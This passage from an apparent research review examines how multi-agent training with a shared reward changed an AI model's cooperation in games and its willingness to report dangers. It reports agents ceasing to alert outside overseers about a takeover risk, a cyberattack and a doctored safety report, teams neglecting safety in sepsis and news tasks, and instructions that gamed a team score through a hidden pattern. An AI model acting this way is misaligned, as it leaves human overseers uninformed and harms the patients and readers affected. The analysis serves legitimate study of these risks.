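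- **Stag hunt.** Eight agents play three rounds. An agent that hunts hare gets 4 tokens for certain. Hunting stag pays more, but only if at least six agents do it.
- **Commons.** Agents fish from a shared stock. They know how much they can take without depleting it, and can report one another to an authority.
- **Intergroup.** Each agent belongs to one of two teams. It can keep its tokens, give them to its own team, put them into a pool that benefits all eight agents, or spend them against the other team.
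- **Self-sacrifice.** A crew of eight is running out of breathing gas. Two of them have to leave, apparently to their deaths, for the other six to survive.

| Measure | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of endowment given | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods with punishment: share given | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag hunt: share choosing stag | 98% | steady fall after step 100 | 56% |
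| Commons: catch requested, relative to the sustainable amount | 1.00–1.06 | 1.00–1.06 | 1.06 |
| Intergroup: tokens spent against the other team | 56% | about 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
| Self-sacrifice: average survivors | 5.23 | 5.60 at steps 186–190 | 5.10 |

#### The stag hunt

The clearest trend was in the stag hunt, where the number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. The agents' reasoning became more cautious, but not more selfish. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 on. The share that used explicitly self-interested language fell from 30% at step 50 to 18–25% in the last three versions. At step 180, one agent noted that only four agents had hunted stag in the first round and decided to take the sure 4 tokens again.

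That choice makes sense for an agent that wants tokens for itself, but probably not for one that wants them for the group. Suppose a failed hunt pays nothing, a successful one pays each hunter $S$ tokens, and an agent expects each of the other seven to hunt stag with probability 0.56. At least five of them will do so about 34% of the time, so an agent that counts only its own tokens should join if $S$ is above 4/0.34, or about 12.

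An agent that counts everyone's tokens has a stronger reason to join, because it may be the sixth hunter that the other five need. Exactly five others hunt stag 22% of the time, and joining them earns the group $6S$. Another 11% of the time, the hunt would succeed anyway and joining adds $S$. Joining always gives up the sure 4 tokens, so the expected change in the group's total is

$$0.224 \times 6S + 0.112 \times S - 4 \approx 1.46S - 4$$

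This is positive if $S$ is above 2.75, and stag is only worth hunting at all if $S$ is above 4. An agent trying to maximize the group's tokens should therefore have kept hunting stag, unless it was very pessimistic about whether the others would hunt. For example, if it expected each of them to hunt with probability 0.4, it should join only if $S$ was above about 8.

#### The other games

In the public goods game, whether cooperation rose or fell depends on which versions we compare. The last version gave about as much as the first, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Every version started generously, but giving collapsed over the rounds more often in later versions. At step 100, nobody gave anything in the final round in 23% of runs, compared with 71% from step 150 on. Human contributions also usually start fairly high and decline, and researchers have used costly punishment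 to sustain them, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study of language models in these games.

Agents in the intergroup game showed less hostility but little concern for the good of all eight agents. As they spent less against the other team, they kept about half or more of the freed tokens, which raised the share they kept from 20% to 47–58%. They gave the rest to their own team, and never put more than 1% of their tokens in the pool that benefited everyone. An agent that cared about its own team, which is the group a shared reward covers, could still ignore that pool, but it would have less reason to keep so much for itself.

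In the commons game, the fish stock never collapsed and no agent used the reporting authority. This is only weak evidence of concern for the group, because agents could succeed by following a number they had been given.

The crew in the self-sacrifice game got better at organizing itself. Deaths beyond the necessary two fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, two of the 30 crews drew lots, but most of the agents drawn didn't leave and nobody replaced them. One had offered to leave if the group thought it should, and was still aboard when the gas ran out. If nobody survived in those two runs, the other 28 averaged about 5.5 survivors, still more than at step 50.

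### Cooperation with conditions

Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation became more conditional, with the model neither simply selfish nor collective-minded. In their reading, cooperation persists when agents can enforce it or when it brings a benefit within the game, but declines when it depends on trust or brings no such benefit.

The two versions of the public goods game support this reading well, because adding punishment kept contributions near the maximum even at step 150. The self-sacrifice game fits it less well, because agents left when needed in nearly every run, even though they got nothing for leaving and nobody enforced the lottery.

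Conditional cooperation can be reasonable. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) looks for strategies that encourage others to cooperate but stop cooperating with partners that don't, since others can exploit an agent that always cooperates. In the stag hunt, though, nobody can exploit a cooperator, because an agent that hunts hare gets 4 tokens whatever the others do and gains nothing from their failed hunt.

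### Refusing to do harm, but not reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also put groups of agents in three scenarios where they could report a danger to humans. In one, the agents could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for an unsolvable task.

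The agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every step tested. Reporting changed much more:

- **Taking control.** At step 50, agents reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run. From step 100 on, they reported to the inspector or petitioned the committee in at most 7% of runs.
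- **Cyberattack.** The share of runs with a report fell from 77% at step 50 to 20% at step 100, and was between 0% and 3% from step 150 on.
- **Doctored report.** The share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68% to 36–38% at steps 165–170, recovered to 68% at step 190 and ended at 53%.

The agents mostly still recognized the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting humans in 97–100% of runs up to step 180. That share fell to 90% at steps 186–190 and 70% at step 200. However, at step 186 the researchers changed the model that controlled the agents applying the pressure, which may have contributed to this late fall. The change can't explain the fall in reporting, which came much earlier.

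Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They suggest that agents learned to focus on their immediate setting because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside it, but they note that their experiments don't isolate the cause. A missing reward can't be the whole explanation. If agents had no occasion to report anything during training, no update acted on reporting directly, so the habit must have weakened as a side effect of learning something else. Perhaps they learned to spend their limited time on the task, or to raise problems only with teammates. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why reports to the regulator recovered after step 170.

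### Other explanations for the changes

#### Cooperation that fits only the training tasks

The simplest explanation is that the agents learned cooperative habits that raised the score in their training tasks, such as reviewing a teammate's code, and that these habits don't apply to a stag hunt. If so, they learned a proxy for the team's goal.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that a team score can even make agents stop helping each other. In the paper's game, each of two agents chooses from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must take a penalty and give up a reward of its own. It can then post a warning. The team score combines individual rewards with a large bonus if both agents choose correctly.

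Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' instructions to raise their scores. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, the success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid to check for each other fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the fact that the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, it fell to 0%. The experiment changed the agents' instructions, not their weights, but training the weights on a team score could favor a similar shortcut.

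#### Tokens of one's own

The games may also have measured something other than what the shared reward taught. During training, Avalon-M1's agents never had to choose between their own reward and the team's. A model that had learned to raise whatever score a task gives it would have worked for the team in training, but might try to maximize its own tokens in the public goods game.

Researchers could test this by rerunning the games and changing only the payoffs, so that every agent receives the group's total. If later versions went back to hunting stag, that would show they can still pursue a shared objective when a task gives them one. If they kept choosing hare, the cause would be their expectations about one another or a general preference for safe options.

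#### A taste for safe bets

In part of Avalon-M1's training, Zarov and colleagues deliberately made it averse to risk. For tasks such as growing a betting bankroll, they used an objective close to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a bet is equally likely to double or halve the bankroll. On average it multiplies the money by 1.25, but it leaves the expected logarithm unchanged, so an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm is indifferent to the bet.

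Training with a risk-averse objective may have taught the model to prefer guaranteed payoffs in general, which would explain why agents in the stag hunt mentioned safety, but not self-interest, more often. This objective isn't part of the shared-reward method, so a training run without it could separate its effect from that of the shared reward.

#### What other kinds of training do

Training without any team reward can also change how much models cooperate. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models at three stages: the original model, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games.

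When the models could see the last 40 rounds, models from both later training stages cooperated less on average than the original models in each of the six games where the only choice was whether to cooperate. In the public goods game, the mathematics model DeepSeekMath contributed about 99% of the time originally, 36% after training on examples and 4% after reinforcement learning. But Zephyr's contribution rate rose from 48% to 54% and then 89%.

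All ten versions of Avalon-M1-Mini had already trained on examples, so the relevant comparison is between the last two stages. Between those stages, the average change was a fall of 0.8 percentage points in the public goods game and a rise of 1.6 points in the game most like the stag hunt. The standard deviation among the seven models was about 20 points in the first game and 8 in the second. Ordinary post-training could therefore plausibly produce changes like Avalon-M1's in the public goods game, but a fall of 42 points in the stag hunt would be unusual. The comparison is rough because the games had different numbers of players and rounds.

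Longer reasoning might also reduce cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models in every model family it tested, and that groups with a larger share of reasoning models cooperated less. In the stag hunt, Avalon-M1's agents cooperated less as their reasoning grew from about 700 words each to about 1,100. Thinking longer may have led them to find more reasons for caution, or the same training may have caused both changes separately.

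#### One training run

All these results come from one training run of one model. Repeating a game 30 times shows how reliably one version of the model behaves, but it can't show whether a second training run would produce the same changes. Public goods contributions and reports to the regulator both fell in the middle of training and recovered by step 190. The time limit and batch size also grew during the run, and the mix of tasks changed. A second run with the same reward but a different order of tasks would show whether these swings are related to the reward.

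### Teams that never trained together

Teams can also behave less ethically than a single agent, even if nobody trained them as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same business tasks to single agents and to teams. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics.

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the ethics gap. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents with a narrow task often didn't consider the ethics of the whole project. When other agents raised concerns, their teammates ignored them and stopped emailing them. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a gap of 0.14 in a news recommendation task didn't change. The researchers didn't find a similar general gap with two GPT models.

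#### Sepsis and fake news

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such gaps. They compared one coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Both goals couldn't be met on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the agents had to choose which one to give up. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within the budget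 means treating at most 14 patients, which misses at least half the cases.

The other task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain almost no misinformation. These goals also conflicted because the most popular articles in the data were mostly misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the single agent scored on safety, based on about 30 runs of each setup. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

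| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a model's gap on one task is a poor guide to its team behavior on another.

#### Leaving it to someone else

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in a group fail to prevent a harm they would prevent alone. A coder responsible for one part of the program may never run the whole program, or may notice that it misses sepsis cases but treat that as someone else's problem.

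To measure this, they had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the gap to 4 points, so the behaviors account for 84% of it. On the news task, they account for 16% of a 12-point gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant.

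The 84% isn't a causal estimate, because the researchers observed these behaviors but didn't control them. For example, a manager's description of the subtasks might affect both how much the coders test and how safe the program is.

They did control how each team was organized, which provides stronger evidence. They had the manager write down safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. Together, these changes raised the sepsis score by 32 points, enough to close the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work. This is what we would expect if agents neglect a problem that no single agent is responsible for. The successful combination added only about 9 points on the news task.

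### How much can we attribute to the shared reward?

Srinivasan and colleagues assembled their teams from released models by giving each agent a role and instructions. Neither they nor Shen and colleagues trained the agents together. A team can therefore neglect a safety goal without having trained on a shared reward. If we had results only for the final version of Avalon-M1-Mini, its failure to report dangers would be weak evidence about the effect of its training.

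But Zarov and colleagues tested several versions of the model in the same scenarios. At step 50 the agents were already in a group, and they reported the takeover risk in every run. Being in a group can't alone explain why they later stopped, so something in the training must have changed their behavior. The shared reward may have caused the change, or the model may have gotten better at keeping to an assigned role. That improvement could make diffusion of responsibility worse, and it could also happen in training with individual rewards.

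An easy first test would be to put a single agent from each saved version in the same scenarios. If the lone agent also stopped reporting in later versions, the agents in the groups weren't just leaving the reporting to one another. If it kept reporting, diffusion of responsibility would be the more likely explanation.

To test whether the shared reward caused either result, researchers would need to train the same model several times on the same team tasks, with a shared reward in some runs and individual credit in others, and then repeat the games and scenarios. If stag hunting and reporting fell equally in both sets of runs, the cause would be something the runs had in common, such as the deadline, the tasks or the risk-averse objective.
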